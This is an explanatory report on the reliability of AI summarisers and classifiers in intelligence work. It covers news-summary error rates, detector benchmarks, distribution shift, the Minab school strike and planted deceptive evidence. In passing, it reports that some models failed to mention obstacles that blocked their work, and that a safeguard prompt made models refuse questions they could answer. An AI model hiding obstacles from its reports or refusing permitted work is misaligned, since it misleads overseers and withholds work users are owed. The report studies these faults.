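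In 54 per cent of its answers, Gemini attributed information to a broadcaster, in phrases such as "according to Radio France", without a link that supported the attribution. No other assistant did this in more than 4 per cent. The EBU and BBC suspect that asking for a particular broadcaster's reporting prompted this wording. An analyst who asks a summariser to rely on a trusted stream of reporting might likewise get that stream's name attached to claims from elsewhere, and links to sources would help only if a reviewer could follow them.

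These results come from news questions put to mid-2025 assistants that searched the web themselves. The questions were ordinary ones from audiences, not designed to trip the assistants up, and the sources were mostly clean published text, unlike a garbled phone call. In the BBC's own evaluations, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 per cent in December 2024 to 37 per cent in mid-2025. However, the two rounds used different questions and product versions, and the later one included fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle worst.

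Later measurements do not show a clear further improvement. In January 2026, PBC presented a replication with 60 questions each for ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. According to Markowska, 46 per cent of the answers had at least one significant issue, 27 per cent had serious sourcing problems and 19 per cent had serious inaccuracies, almost the same as in the larger study. With 180 answers, the first figure has a margin of error of about seven points either way. That rate was 33 per cent for questions drawn from national newspapers and 60 per cent for those drawn from specialist magazines. These groups are small, but the gap suggests that summaries of technical reporting may be less reliable.

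Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports more favourable results. The British fact-checking charity asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the responses by hand. Many were accurate, and none repeated the central false claims on sensitive civic topics. The recurring faults were presenting out-of-date figures as current and leaving out conditions, such as presenting a rule for one UK nation as if it applied to all four. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* was still quoting the 45 per cent figure.

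### Polished summaries with less in them

Web assistants make errors in both search and writing. Liu and colleagues tested the writing alone by giving five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5) the same documents that human summarisers had worked from. The five datasets included news, science articles, groups of documents on one subject, and European Union legal texts in 24 languages. For each item, three crowd workers who did not know the source of each summary rated one human summary and five machine summaries from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six.

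The workers ranked the human summary above any given model's summary in 66 to 90 per cent of comparisons. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the humans on coherence. The researchers then had the five models judge the summaries, excluding each model's verdicts on its own work, and the models also preferred the human summaries. Four automatic fact-checking methods gave human summaries average scores 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models' summaries.

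The gaps on the five-point scale are modest, and crowd workers may struggle to judge whether a summary of a very long legal text is faithful. Developers have also since released stronger models. The pattern still matters for intelligence because the machine summaries did best on fluency, the quality a hurried reader notices first. A minister who has not read the sources cannot judge whether half a page contains the right facts.

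The researchers also found that models followed the order of the source more closely than people did and compressed it less. Human summarisers rearranged material to fit an argument. An intelligence reader usually wants the most important point first, and that point may appear late in the source.

### What automatic detectors can catch

Checking by hand is slow. Journalists in the EBU and BBC study reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. Engineers have therefore built programs called detectors, which compare a summary with its source and score how well the source supports it. Some use a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and others ask an LLM.

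*LongNovel* (2026) tests such detectors on long documents. It uses passages of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens from Chinese novels and English book chapters, because a reader of fiction has to infer much from dialogue and events. Half of its 600 test summaries contain errors of eight types, such as wrong numbers, reversed causes and invented events. Some errors came from real LLM summaries, and others from LLMs instructed to corrupt accurate human-written summaries. Each detector had to decide whether a summary contained an error.

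The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries a detector catches and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing at random gives 50 per cent.

| Detector | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 67% | 68% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79% | 77% | 81% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59% | 58% | 60% | 58% |
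| Qwen3-32B, trained further on this task | 78% | 80% | 75% | 72% |

*LongNovel* describes a general decline with length, which the table supports for Claude but not for DeepSeek. Each figure at the two longest settings is based on only 100 summaries, so the true value for GPT-5.2 at 100,000 tokens could be anywhere from 65 to 82 per cent. A majority vote among three models did no better than the best model alone, perhaps because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

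A detector that scores 80 per cent can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of faulty summaries and passes 80 per cent of sound ones, and one summary in ten is faulty. Out of 100 summaries, it will flag 26, of which only eight are faulty, and it will miss two faulty ones. The same base-rate effect makes most triage alarms false, and it does not show up in a test set where half the summaries are faulty.

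Some of the detectors' mistakes are worrying for intelligence work. The detectors flagged accurate sentences because the wording differed from the novel's, and sometimes offered a "correction" identical to the original. They also failed to match correct general descriptions to the specific actions they summarised. Analysts make this kind of connection when they conclude from reports of fuel deliveries, cancelled leave and loaded trucks that a brigade is preparing to deploy.

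*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested how sensitive six widely used detectors are to wording. GPT-4o rewrote summaries of science fiction, court judgments and computer science papers in seven ways that should not affect factual accuracy, such as using synonyms or shorter sentences, so a sound detector's score should barely move. One rewrite used equivalent negations, which would turn "the brigade remains in barracks" into "the brigade has not left barracks". All six detectors' scores shifted to some degree, and UniEval failed on equivalent negations in every dataset. The researchers used an automatic entailment model to check that the rewrites kept their meaning, so some of the shifts may reflect real changes that the check missed.

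The usual method for long documents retrieves the parts of the source most similar to each summary sentence, scores the sentence against each part and keeps the highest score. It then averages these scores over the whole summary. Averaging can hide an invention. If one sentence out of 20 is invented and scores zero while the others score 1, the summary still gets 0.95. Keeping the highest score causes problems when sources conflict. If one intercept reports that the brigade is moving and a later one reports that its commander has cancelled the order, a sentence based on the earlier intercept will still score well. Mujahid and colleagues also found the detectors less reliable on sentences that resemble many parts of the source, as key judgements often do because they condense many reports.

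### Why omission is the hardest error to find

A reviewer who sees a fabricated detail in a summary, such as the date "14 March", can ask where it came from. Omissions are harder to find because nothing in the summary shows what is missing. The reviewer has to go back to the sources, list what they contain, decide what the reader needed and check whether the summary includes it.

Most omissions in a summary are appropriate. If the thirty passages contain 300 separate facts and half a page has room for 20, the summary must omit 280, and perhaps two of those are serious losses. Which omissions are serious also depends on the reader. A logistics officer may need the condition about fuel, while a diplomat may care more that the claim comes from one source. A detector that compares the summary with the source cannot determine by itself which omissions are serious.

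Current models still have trouble with this kind of selection. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. On research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings. Summarising intelligence requires a similar skill, although Epoch AI's tasks used its own research rather than intercepted traffic.

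A summariser can also omit problems it met while doing the work. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that, in two tests, its new models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions. If a summariser cannot open the file with Tuesday's intercepts and writes its weekly digest without saying so, every statement may still be faithful to the passages it read. Comparing the digest with those passages would not reveal the gap, and only a record of which files the system opened would.

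### COVERAGE-TRACE: changing the source to find what is missing

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) proposes a test for whether a summary omits a particular fact. The test is to change that fact in the source and see whether the summary becomes less probable. Its probability should fall if it expresses the fact and change little if it leaves the fact out.

The procedure starts with someone choosing one fact, such as the destination in "the 4th Brigade may move to the border". The program replaces it with a plausible alternative of the same type, so that the source now reads "to the coast", and leaves everything else alone. The summary also stays exactly as it was. A scoring model then goes through the summary token by token, once with the original source and once with the altered one. At each step, it computes the probability it would have given to the token that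 is actually there. For a summary S of T tokens and a source X, the program averages the logarithms of these probabilities:

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × Σ log p(token t | X, earlier tokens of S).

The quantity of interest is the drop caused by the replacement:

Δ = ℓ(S | original source) − ℓ(S | altered source).

Suppose the summary "The 4th Brigade may move to the border" is 12 tokens long, and altering the source cuts the probability of "border" from 90 per cent to 1 per cent without changing the probabilities of the other tokens. Then Δ = (log 0.90 − log 0.01) / 12, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. For the shorter summary "The 4th Brigade may move", Δ would be close to zero, which suggests that the destination is missing. Because a single replacement may be an odd choice, the full method averages Δ over up to three replacements.

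Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of summaries drawn from QMSum, a collection of meeting transcripts. The summaries in each pair were identical except that a rule-based edit had removed the chosen fact from one of them or made it vague. For instance, "nearly three quarters of primary schools" became "a large share". Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, scored the summaries.

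The researchers report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen summary with the omission a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen summary without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. COVERAGE-TRACE reached between 0.76 and 0.83, depending on the scoring model. The best alternative, a model that judged whether the summary implied the fact, reached 0.64. Asking an LLM eight times whether the summary omitted anything gave 0.55. That LLM was fairly small, and several of the alternatives were the researchers' own adaptations of published methods, so stronger versions might narrow the gap.

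Two control experiments support the idea that the score responds to the chosen fact and not to any disturbance of the text. The AUROC fell to between 0.53 and 0.55 when the researchers used replacements meant for a different example, and it was near 0.5 when they deleted an unrelated part of the source. Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it, which makes the method easier to apply.

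The method's main weakness is rewording. Changing "simple" to "straightforward" in the source barely alters the meaning, but it can still lower the probability of a summary that contains "simple". When the researchers measured the effect of such harmless rewrites and subtracted it, the AUROC of the version with one replacement per fact fell from 0.71–0.78 to 0.59–0.62. Much of the signal therefore came from shared words. The method may fail on summaries from an LLM that paraphrases heavily, even when they keep every fact.

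Performance also varied with the type of fact. With one of the scoring models and a single replacement, the AUROC was 0.89 for quantities, 0.77 for qualifications and 0.72 for the reasons behind decisions. Each group had only 20 to 24 pairs, so the ranking is tentative. But the caveats that intelligence rules protect, such as "may" and "according to one source", are qualifications, and the method performed worse on those than on quantities. An automated check found construction defects in 12 of the 80 pairs, although excluding them changed the results little.

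An agency using COVERAGE-TRACE would need the scoring model's token probabilities, which it would have if it ran an open-weight model on its own computers. It would also need a list of facts to test, since the method does not choose them. Software could collect every number, date, attribution and "may" from the thirty passages and test each in turn. Unexpected details would be harder to list in advance, such as an officer mentioning in an otherwise routine call that the hospital near the border has sent its patients home.

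## When new data no longer resemble the training data

The triage classifier in the border example may do well in March and badly by October because the traffic no longer resembles its training data, a problem called distribution shift. It takes three forms, which differ in how an agency can detect and respond to them.

### Three forms of shift

In this section, x is an input, such as the text of a message, and y is its correct label, "relevant" or "irrelevant". P(x) describes how often each kind of message appears. P(y) is the share of messages that are relevant. P(y given x) is the probability that a message with a particular text is relevant. A classifier estimates this last probability from its training examples. The names below are those used in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a guide for radiologists, who face the same problem when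 a hospital changes its scanners or its patients.

| Form | What changes | What stays the same | Intelligence example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of inputs | P(y given x) | Refugees bring a new dialect into the traffic |
| Prior probability shift | P(y), the frequency of the target | P(x given y), what relevant and irrelevant messages look like | Officers suddenly stop talking |
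| Concept drift | P(y given x), the meaning of an input | Often P(x) | A code word gets a new meaning |

The new dialect does not change which messages are relevant, and a fluent speaker would still pick out the same ones. The classifier fails because its training set held few examples in that dialect, so its estimates for those messages are little better than guesses.

Suppose that in spring the officers say "flour" when they mean ammunition. In autumn, as part of a routine code change, they switch to "sugar" and use "flour" for bread rations. The message "the flour arrives on Thursday" was relevant in May but is irrelevant in October. A classifier trained on the spring messages has learned a rule that no longer holds.

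### What a sudden quiet does to precision

A numerical example helps explain the second form. Suppose a channel carries 10,000 messages a week, and the classifier finds 90 per cent of the relevant ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. In a normal week, one message in ten is relevant. Then the officers go quiet, other people's calls fill the channel, and the share of relevant messages drops to one in a hundred.

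| | 10% relevant | 1% relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant messages | 1,000 | 100 |
| Relevant messages flagged | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| All flags | 1,350 | 585 |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |

The model is unchanged, and so are its recall and false-alarm rate. Precision has collapsed because of the base-rate effect that makes most triage alarms false. The number of flags falls by 57 per cent while relevant traffic falls by 90 per cent, so an analyst who judges activity by the flags would underestimate the drop. That matters because an army may go silent just before it moves, and a classifier that scores one message at a time cannot flag an absence of messages. When the officers start talking again, precision recovers to 67 per cent, but the number of missed messages rises from 10 a week to 100.

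If engineers know the new share of relevant messages, they can correct the model's stated probabilities without retraining it. The odds that a random message is relevant were 1 to 9 and are now 1 to 99, 11 times lower. A flagged message with odds of 2 to 1 in a normal week therefore has odds of 2 to 11 in the quiet one, which is the 15 per cent in the table. Like any recalibration, this does not restore the lost precision.

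### How models age

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) measured how quickly a model's predictions worsen as the model ages. The researchers combined four standard kinds of model, including a linear regression and a neural network, with 32 datasets on weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. They simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one, a model learned from one year of data ending on a random date and made predictions for a later period. The researchers divided its error in that period by its error at training, so a ratio of 2 means the error had doubled. Quality fell with age in 91 per cent of the 128 combinations.

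The researchers had chosen datasets without abrupt changes and models that predicted well at the start, so conditions were favourable. Some errors grew slowly, but one neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear model on the same dataset stayed accurate. Other models kept a steady typical error while the gap between their better and worse results widened, which a manager who tracked only the average would miss. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had higher error peaks, and a more regular yearly cycle of errors, than one trained on a full year.

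Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a distinct phenomenon, which changes in the data can trigger but not fully explain. Their comparison of two models on one dataset supports only the narrower claim that the choice of model affects how much a given change in the data harms performance. It does not show that a model would get worse if the data stayed the same. The study also predates the wide use of LLMs, and its models predicted quantities such as the next day's temperature, so its 91 per cent figure is not an estimate for triage or summarising. Voutaz wrote in 2025 that the field still lacked a comprehensive benchmark of drift for large models.

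The best-known military figures come from image recognition. Voutaz notes that models which detect objects in thermal surveillance images perform much worse as temperature and humidity change with the seasons. Maven, the Pentagon's main AI programme for targeting, began by recognising objects in drone footage. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

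This looks like covariate shift, since snow on a tank changes the pixels but not the correct label. Part of the fall in performance may instead occur because haze removes information from the image. Human analysts also see less through haze, and training on hazy images would not restore details the camera did not record.

The figures also describe an older product. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, by the time of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, Palantir's Maven Smart System was combining radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield and proposing courses of action to strike units. An accuracy rate for recognising objects would not describe that whole system, and the 2024 rate may no longer apply even to its image recognition. The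 underlying difficulty remains. Air Force Times also spoke to Ukrainian drone companies, and one interviewee said that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them.

### Old knowledge against new evidence

LLMs can also be out of date because their parametric knowledge, the knowledge encoded in their parameters, extends only to the knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training text ends. When an LLM summarises a passage, the probability of each next word depends on both the passage and the parameters. Suppose hundreds of training documents name General Orlov as commander of the 4th Brigade, and a new intercept mentions that Colonel Petrenko took over last week. "The brigade's commander, General Orlov" may still be the more probable continuation, and the summary would then name the former commander.

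Testing models without giving them a source passage shows how much they depend on their training text. In *RealFactBench* (2025), a test of fact-checking, GPT-4o correctly judged 70 per cent of claims from before 2024 and 49 per cent of claims from after the start of 2025. The two groups contained different claims, so the later ones may also have been harder.

A summariser is given passages, which close most of this gap. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, asked six models from 2024 and 2025 1,802 questions about events after their knowledge cutoffs. Without a passage, the models answered between 1 and 10 per cent correctly. With a short news-style passage that supported the right answer, they answered 72 to 87 per cent correctly. Even the best model failed to give the new fact about one time in eight, although the passage contained it.

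A prompt intended as a safeguard made this worse. It told the models to check first whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, to answer mainly from it if so, and otherwise to decline. Accuracy on true passages fell in all six models, to between 56 and 84 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 72 to 56 per cent, and it refused to answer 290 questions it had previously answered correctly. In an intelligence summary, a refusal of this kind would leave out the news.

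Another prompt told the models that their own knowledge took precedence and that any passage that contradicted it was probably wrong. On events before the cutoff, this helped the models resist false passages and changed their accuracy on true ones by less than a point. It works there because what the models learned about those events is usually still right. A summariser following this rule would discard the intercept about Colonel Petrenko. On later events, o4-mini, the only model that Lai and Huang tested this way, lost just 2.5 points on true passages. But their questions mostly concern single events, such as whom a president nominated, and seldom a fact that has replaced an older one, so the result is better evidence about missing knowledge than about outdated knowledge.

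Passages that contradict well-known facts come closer to the commander example. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models on pairs of passages, one containing the information needed to answer a question and the other lacking it. On their strict measure, a model scores only if it answers correctly from the first passage and declines to answer from the second. All 39 models scored lower on counterfactual passages than on the originals, and most lost between 40 and 60 per cent of their score. Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, fell from 71 to 35 per cent. Some of the losses were refusals to answer from sufficient passages. Qwen3-8B, run without its reasoning mode, refused 14 per cent of the time with original passages and 46 per cent with counterfactual ones.

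These figures probably overstate the problem in practice. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models reject documents from real searches less often than artificial test passages. Larger models also used the supplied text better on average. But when the researchers gave models passages that contradicted what they had learned, the models changed their answers most readily about facts that never change and least readily about facts that change often. Intelligence summaries are largely about facts that change often, such as who commands a unit and where it is.

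Telling a model the date does not reliably stop it from using outdated information. *CANDY* (2025), a test of fact-checking in Chinese, found cases where models relied on older data they had seen often, despite the time context the user had supplied. On average, the models acknowledged their knowledge cutoff less than 30 per cent of the time.

### Strategic surprise

Intelligence agencies exist partly to prevent strategic surprise, a major attack or upheaval that the government did not see coming. Critics can argue that a model trained on past assessments is weakest at this task. Suppose an agency's file describes ten large exercises near the border, and the troops went home after all ten. A model trained on this file will rate an eleventh build-up as an exercise, and the more exercises the file holds, the more confident the model will be. If the hospital near the border sends its patients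 home this time, the model has no past case from which to learn what that means. The training labels add to the problem because they record what analysts thought important at the time, so the model also learns the analysts' assumptions.

Voutaz describes a similar weakness in statistical systems that forecast wars. Conflict often stays at a low level for a long time before a sudden event, and current methods predict such events poorly. LLMs can fail in a related way when they judge whether a report is plausible, because a true report, such as the first news of a surprise attack, may describe something improbable. One of the systems in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) labelled a real construction accident as fake because the LLM deemed the injury, an impalement on a steel bar, "highly improbable".

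Tests on historical crises can hide this weakness. In *WorldReasoner* (2026), which asked models to forecast events, GPT-5.4 got 69 per cent of the questions right without access to any evidence. Its accuracy fell to 53 per cent when the researchers removed the 65 questions that were already under way before the model's knowledge cutoff. An agency that tests an LLM on the crises of the last decade will likewise overestimate its accuracy, because the training text includes how those crises ended.

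One reply is that human analysts share this fault. In October 1973, Israeli military intelligence took Egypt's preparations for war to be an exercise, partly because earlier build-ups had not led to war. Voutaz adds that models learn from data that people produced, so human biases probably persist in them. On this view, the fair comparison is an agency with the model against the same agency without it. Hughes and colleagues warn that failing to adopt AI could itself lead to a failure of strategic warning, since the decisive report may be among the thousands that nobody reads.

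The reply is right about individual judgement but leaves out a difference in scale. Ten analysts with different careers may each hold a different assumption, and a manager can order one of them to argue that the build-up is real. If all ten use the same model, they get the same assumption, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

The strength of the criticism also depends on the type of model, and is greatest for a classifier trained only on the agency's own labels. An LLM has learned from accounts of many wars, including ones that began with supposed exercises. Anomaly detection looks for departures from normal patterns, so it needs no examples of an attack. Applied to metadata, it could detect the officers' sudden silence, though Voutaz considers large models unsuited to the task because they do not take time into account. Anomaly detection also produces false alarms, because most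 unusual events are harmless.

### How to detect a shift

Changes in the inputs are the easiest to detect, because the agency already has the inputs. Engineers can keep a sample of messages from March and compare it with messages from October. They can count the words that never occurred in the training data, or track the classifier's average score. A more general method is to train a second classifier to tell March messages from October ones. If it is right 90 per cent of the time on messages it was not trained on, the traffic has clearly changed. This test needs only dates as labels, so nobody has to know which messages were relevant.

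A change in the frequency of the target is also visible without labels, as long as relevant messages still look the way they did. If the classifier's recall is r, its false-alarm rate is f and the share of relevant messages is π, it will flag a share

q = πr + (1 − π)f, so π = (q − f) / (r − f).

In the quiet week, the classifier flagged 585 of 10,000 messages, so the estimated share of relevant messages is (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 1 per cent. When relevant messages are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change this estimate a lot. If the true false-alarm rate were 4.5 per cent instead of 5, the estimate would be 1.6 per cent.

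A monitor that takes only the messages as input cannot detect a change in what they mean. If a channel carried exactly the same messages in two autumns, but "flour" meant ammunition in one and bread in the other, the monitor would give the same result for both. To tell them apart, the agency would need another source, such as a satellite image showing whether ammunition had arrived at the depot. In practice, a new meaning often brings some change in wording. For example, "sugar" might become more common, or "flour" might start to appear next to "bakery". The monitor could detect that change, but it could not establish that "flour" no longer meant ammunition.

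Labels come late, and only for some messages, because analysts check only what the classifier flags. If precision falls from 67 to 15 per cent, they will know after about twenty checks, when three flags have proved useful instead of the expected thirteen. A fall from 67 to 60 per cent would take roughly 400 checks to establish. The messages about "sugar" are a worse problem, because the classifier rejects them and no analyst ever labels them.

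An alarm about changed inputs does not prove that a model has become less accurate. Some of the models that Vela and colleagues tested stayed accurate for years while their data drifted considerably. The researchers therefore advise users to measure a model's errors as often as possible, and note that regular retraining requires constant access to recent, correct answers. Such answers are scarce in intelligence work, and retraining on whatever the agency has collected gives an opponent a chance to influence the model.

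### Minab: an old record and an unread note

Some failures look like distribution shift but have a different cause. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the compound of the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which retells a Bloomberg investigation, reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers.

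The Iranian school hit by a US strike had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards base. Satellite images showed a single compound in 2013, but by 2016 the school had a fence and a separate entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A 2018 image showed a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the *Los Angeles Times*. The note never reached commanders, and the database continued to list the site as a military facility. The core of the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

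The military's targeting platform gave a second warning by marking old records as needing a fresh check, but three people told CNN that commanders who wanted to move quickly set those alerts aside (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first, which left fixed sites like this one largely unverified. The *New York Times* reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. This does not quite fit the other accounts, because the fence and the pitch had already been visible for some time by 2019.

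The Minab error came from stale data, not distribution shift. Under distribution shift, a model gives wrong outputs for accurate inputs. In Minab the input was wrong, so any competent reader of the database, human or machine, would have reported a Revolutionary Guards facility. A summary faithful to that record would have been false. A drift monitor would not have flagged the entry, and retraining would not have corrected it. The remedies are to connect the databases, show the age of every record, and hold back targets whose records nobody has checked recently.

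How much AI contributed is in dispute. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who compile target lists years in advance. He reported that Maven uses LLMs such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents, but his sources did not trace the error to a summary. He thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because comparing old and new images, or a simple internet search, could have revealed the school.

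Bloomberg's later investigation attributes a larger role to AI. NDTV reports that the site entered Maven with its old classification and was among the targets recommended for the first day, and that officials said some personnel relied too heavily on the system and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. The Pentagon's own findings might settle the matter, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that in October officials planned to withhold them until after the November midterm elections at the earliest.

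The two accounts are compatible. People left a false entry in a database, Maven passed it on, and some staff relied on a check that the software did not perform. Palantir has reportedly since changed Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Such a flag helps only if someone acts on it, and in February commanders already had alerts that the records were old.

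## False evidence planted for the summariser to find

The Minab record was wrong because nobody had updated it. An opponent can cause the same kind of error on purpose by putting false material where a summariser will find it. Suppose the neighbouring state wants to hide a coming troop movement. Its officers talk on a phone line that they know the other side monitors, and one of them falsely mentions that the 4th Brigade has just started two weeks' leave. The speech model transcribes the call, the classifier flags it, and the LLM writes, "An officer said that the 4th Brigade is on leave." The reader is misinformed even though every program worked as intended.

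Deceptive content is material that an opponent has invented or selected to mislead. It contains no instruction to the model, and a faithful summary will report it. In a fabrication, the summariser supplies the false statement, and a reviewer can expose it by checking the source passages. The same check on the officer's lie would show that the summary matches its source. Prompt injection also relies on planted text, but it works only if the model obeys that text. A model that never followed instructions in its sources would be immune to prompt injection but would still pass on the lie about leave.

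Deceptive content can be true. The officers could send every order about the move by motorcycle courier and keep the monitored line for genuine talk about football and broken heating. Everything said on the intercepted calls would be true, but together the calls would give the false impression that the border was quiet.

### Curveball

In intelligence work, denial means hiding true signs and deception means supplying false ones. Armies have long combined the two. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies concealed their real preparations while using double agents, radio traffic and dummy equipment to suggest a landing near Calais. German analysts received the same story through several channels, all coordinated under one Allied plan.

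A single person can also produce what looks like a large body of evidence. An Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany, codenamed Curveball, told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) circulated nearly 100 reports of his accounts, although American analysts had almost no direct access to him. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell described the laboratories to the UN Security Council and cited four human sources. Curveball was one of them, and the DIA had marked another as a fabricator in 2002. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that virtually all the intelligence on the laboratories had come from Curveball, and that he was a fabricator. He admitted in 2011 that he had invented the story.

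A summariser given those hundred reports without the codename would probably have described a well-documented weapons programme. The summary would have been faithful to the reports, so checking it against them would not have revealed the problem. The reader also needed to know how many people had supplied the information.

### What five reports are worth

Intelligence officers call it circular reporting when one report reaches a reader by several routes and so seems to be independently confirmed. Probability theory can be used to calculate how much this can mislead the reader.

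Suppose an analyst thinks the odds that the brigade will move this week are 1 to 99. A new report multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if a move is coming than if none is. Take a source that would report a move 80 per cent of the time if one were coming and 20 per cent of the time if not, a ratio of 4. If five such sources independently report a move, the odds become

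(1/99) × 4⁵ = 1,024/99, a probability of about 91 per cent.

If four of the five reports are copies of the first, they add no evidence, because they would have repeated its claim whether or not it was true. The odds that the claim is true are then 4/99, a probability of about 4 per cent. If the five reports have two, three or four separate origins, the probability is 14, 39 or 72 per cent respectively.

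*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a practical test of whether sources are independent. A grader identifies each source's "evidence root", which is where its support for the claim ultimately comes from, and then counts the different roots. Two newspapers that reprint one press release share a root, but two reporters who each went to the scene have separate roots, even though they describe the same event.

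That test can fail against a careful opponent. Two officers who read from one script on two different phones appear to be separate first-hand sources, because neither call mentions the script. The analyst can allow for this in the arithmetic. Suppose that, if no move is coming, there is a 1 per cent chance that the neighbouring state stages all five reports to draw troops to the wrong place. If the move is real, five honest sources all report it with probability 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. If it is not, all five reports appear with a probability of about 1.03 per cent, nearly all of it from the staging. The five reports now have a likelihood ratio of about 32 instead of 1,024, and the probability of a move is 24 per cent instead of 91. However many more reports of the same kind arrive, their combined ratio can't exceed 1/0.01, or 100, which would leave the analyst at about 50 per cent.

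### How models respond to copies

Copying is common in news even when nobody intends to deceive. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9 per cent of them to a near-copy at another outlet. In a sample of 150 linked pairs, 82 per cent were real copies, mostly agency stories, articles shared within a media group and syndicated pieces. The rest only shared standard text such as login pages.

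The researchers then tested whether LLMs treat copies as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models could not rely on knowledge from training, and asked four models whether each claim was true. The reports came from invented outlets.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
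|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14 billion) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The figures give the share of false claims that each model accepted. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so they had no other means of telling true from false. Repetition had a large effect on the two smaller models, which ignored the note about a shared source. When all three copies came from one outlet, acceptance fell to zero for Llama and to 62 per cent for phi4, so the number of different outlets named mattered as well as the number of reports.

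Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim when the prompt disclosed that the reports shared a source. It rejected almost every claim when a table listed the same wire story as the origin of each report, with no instruction about what to conclude. But it accepted every claim when three reports used different words, and it still accepted 36 per cent when a note identified them as rewrites of one story. An opponent with an LLM can reword a report at almost no cost.

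Copies still made the models more likely to accept a claim when they could answer "unsure" as well as true or false. With that option, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer claims on one report (11 per cent) and on three copies (59 per cent), but still accepted all of them on three rewordings. With the same option, phi4 accepted 33 per cent on one report and 96 per cent on three copies. Developers have released much stronger models since, and judging a claim is a simpler task than summarising a batch. Prior knowledge also offers some protection, as phi4 accepted only 24 per cent of false claims about well-known facts after three copies, but a model has no such knowledge of a secret troop movement.

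Naming reputable sources does not reliably counteract repetition. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites work on 13 open-weight models in which repetition reversed the models' usual preference for more credible sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that telling models to assess each source's credibility weakened the repetition bias but did not restore their original ranking of sources.

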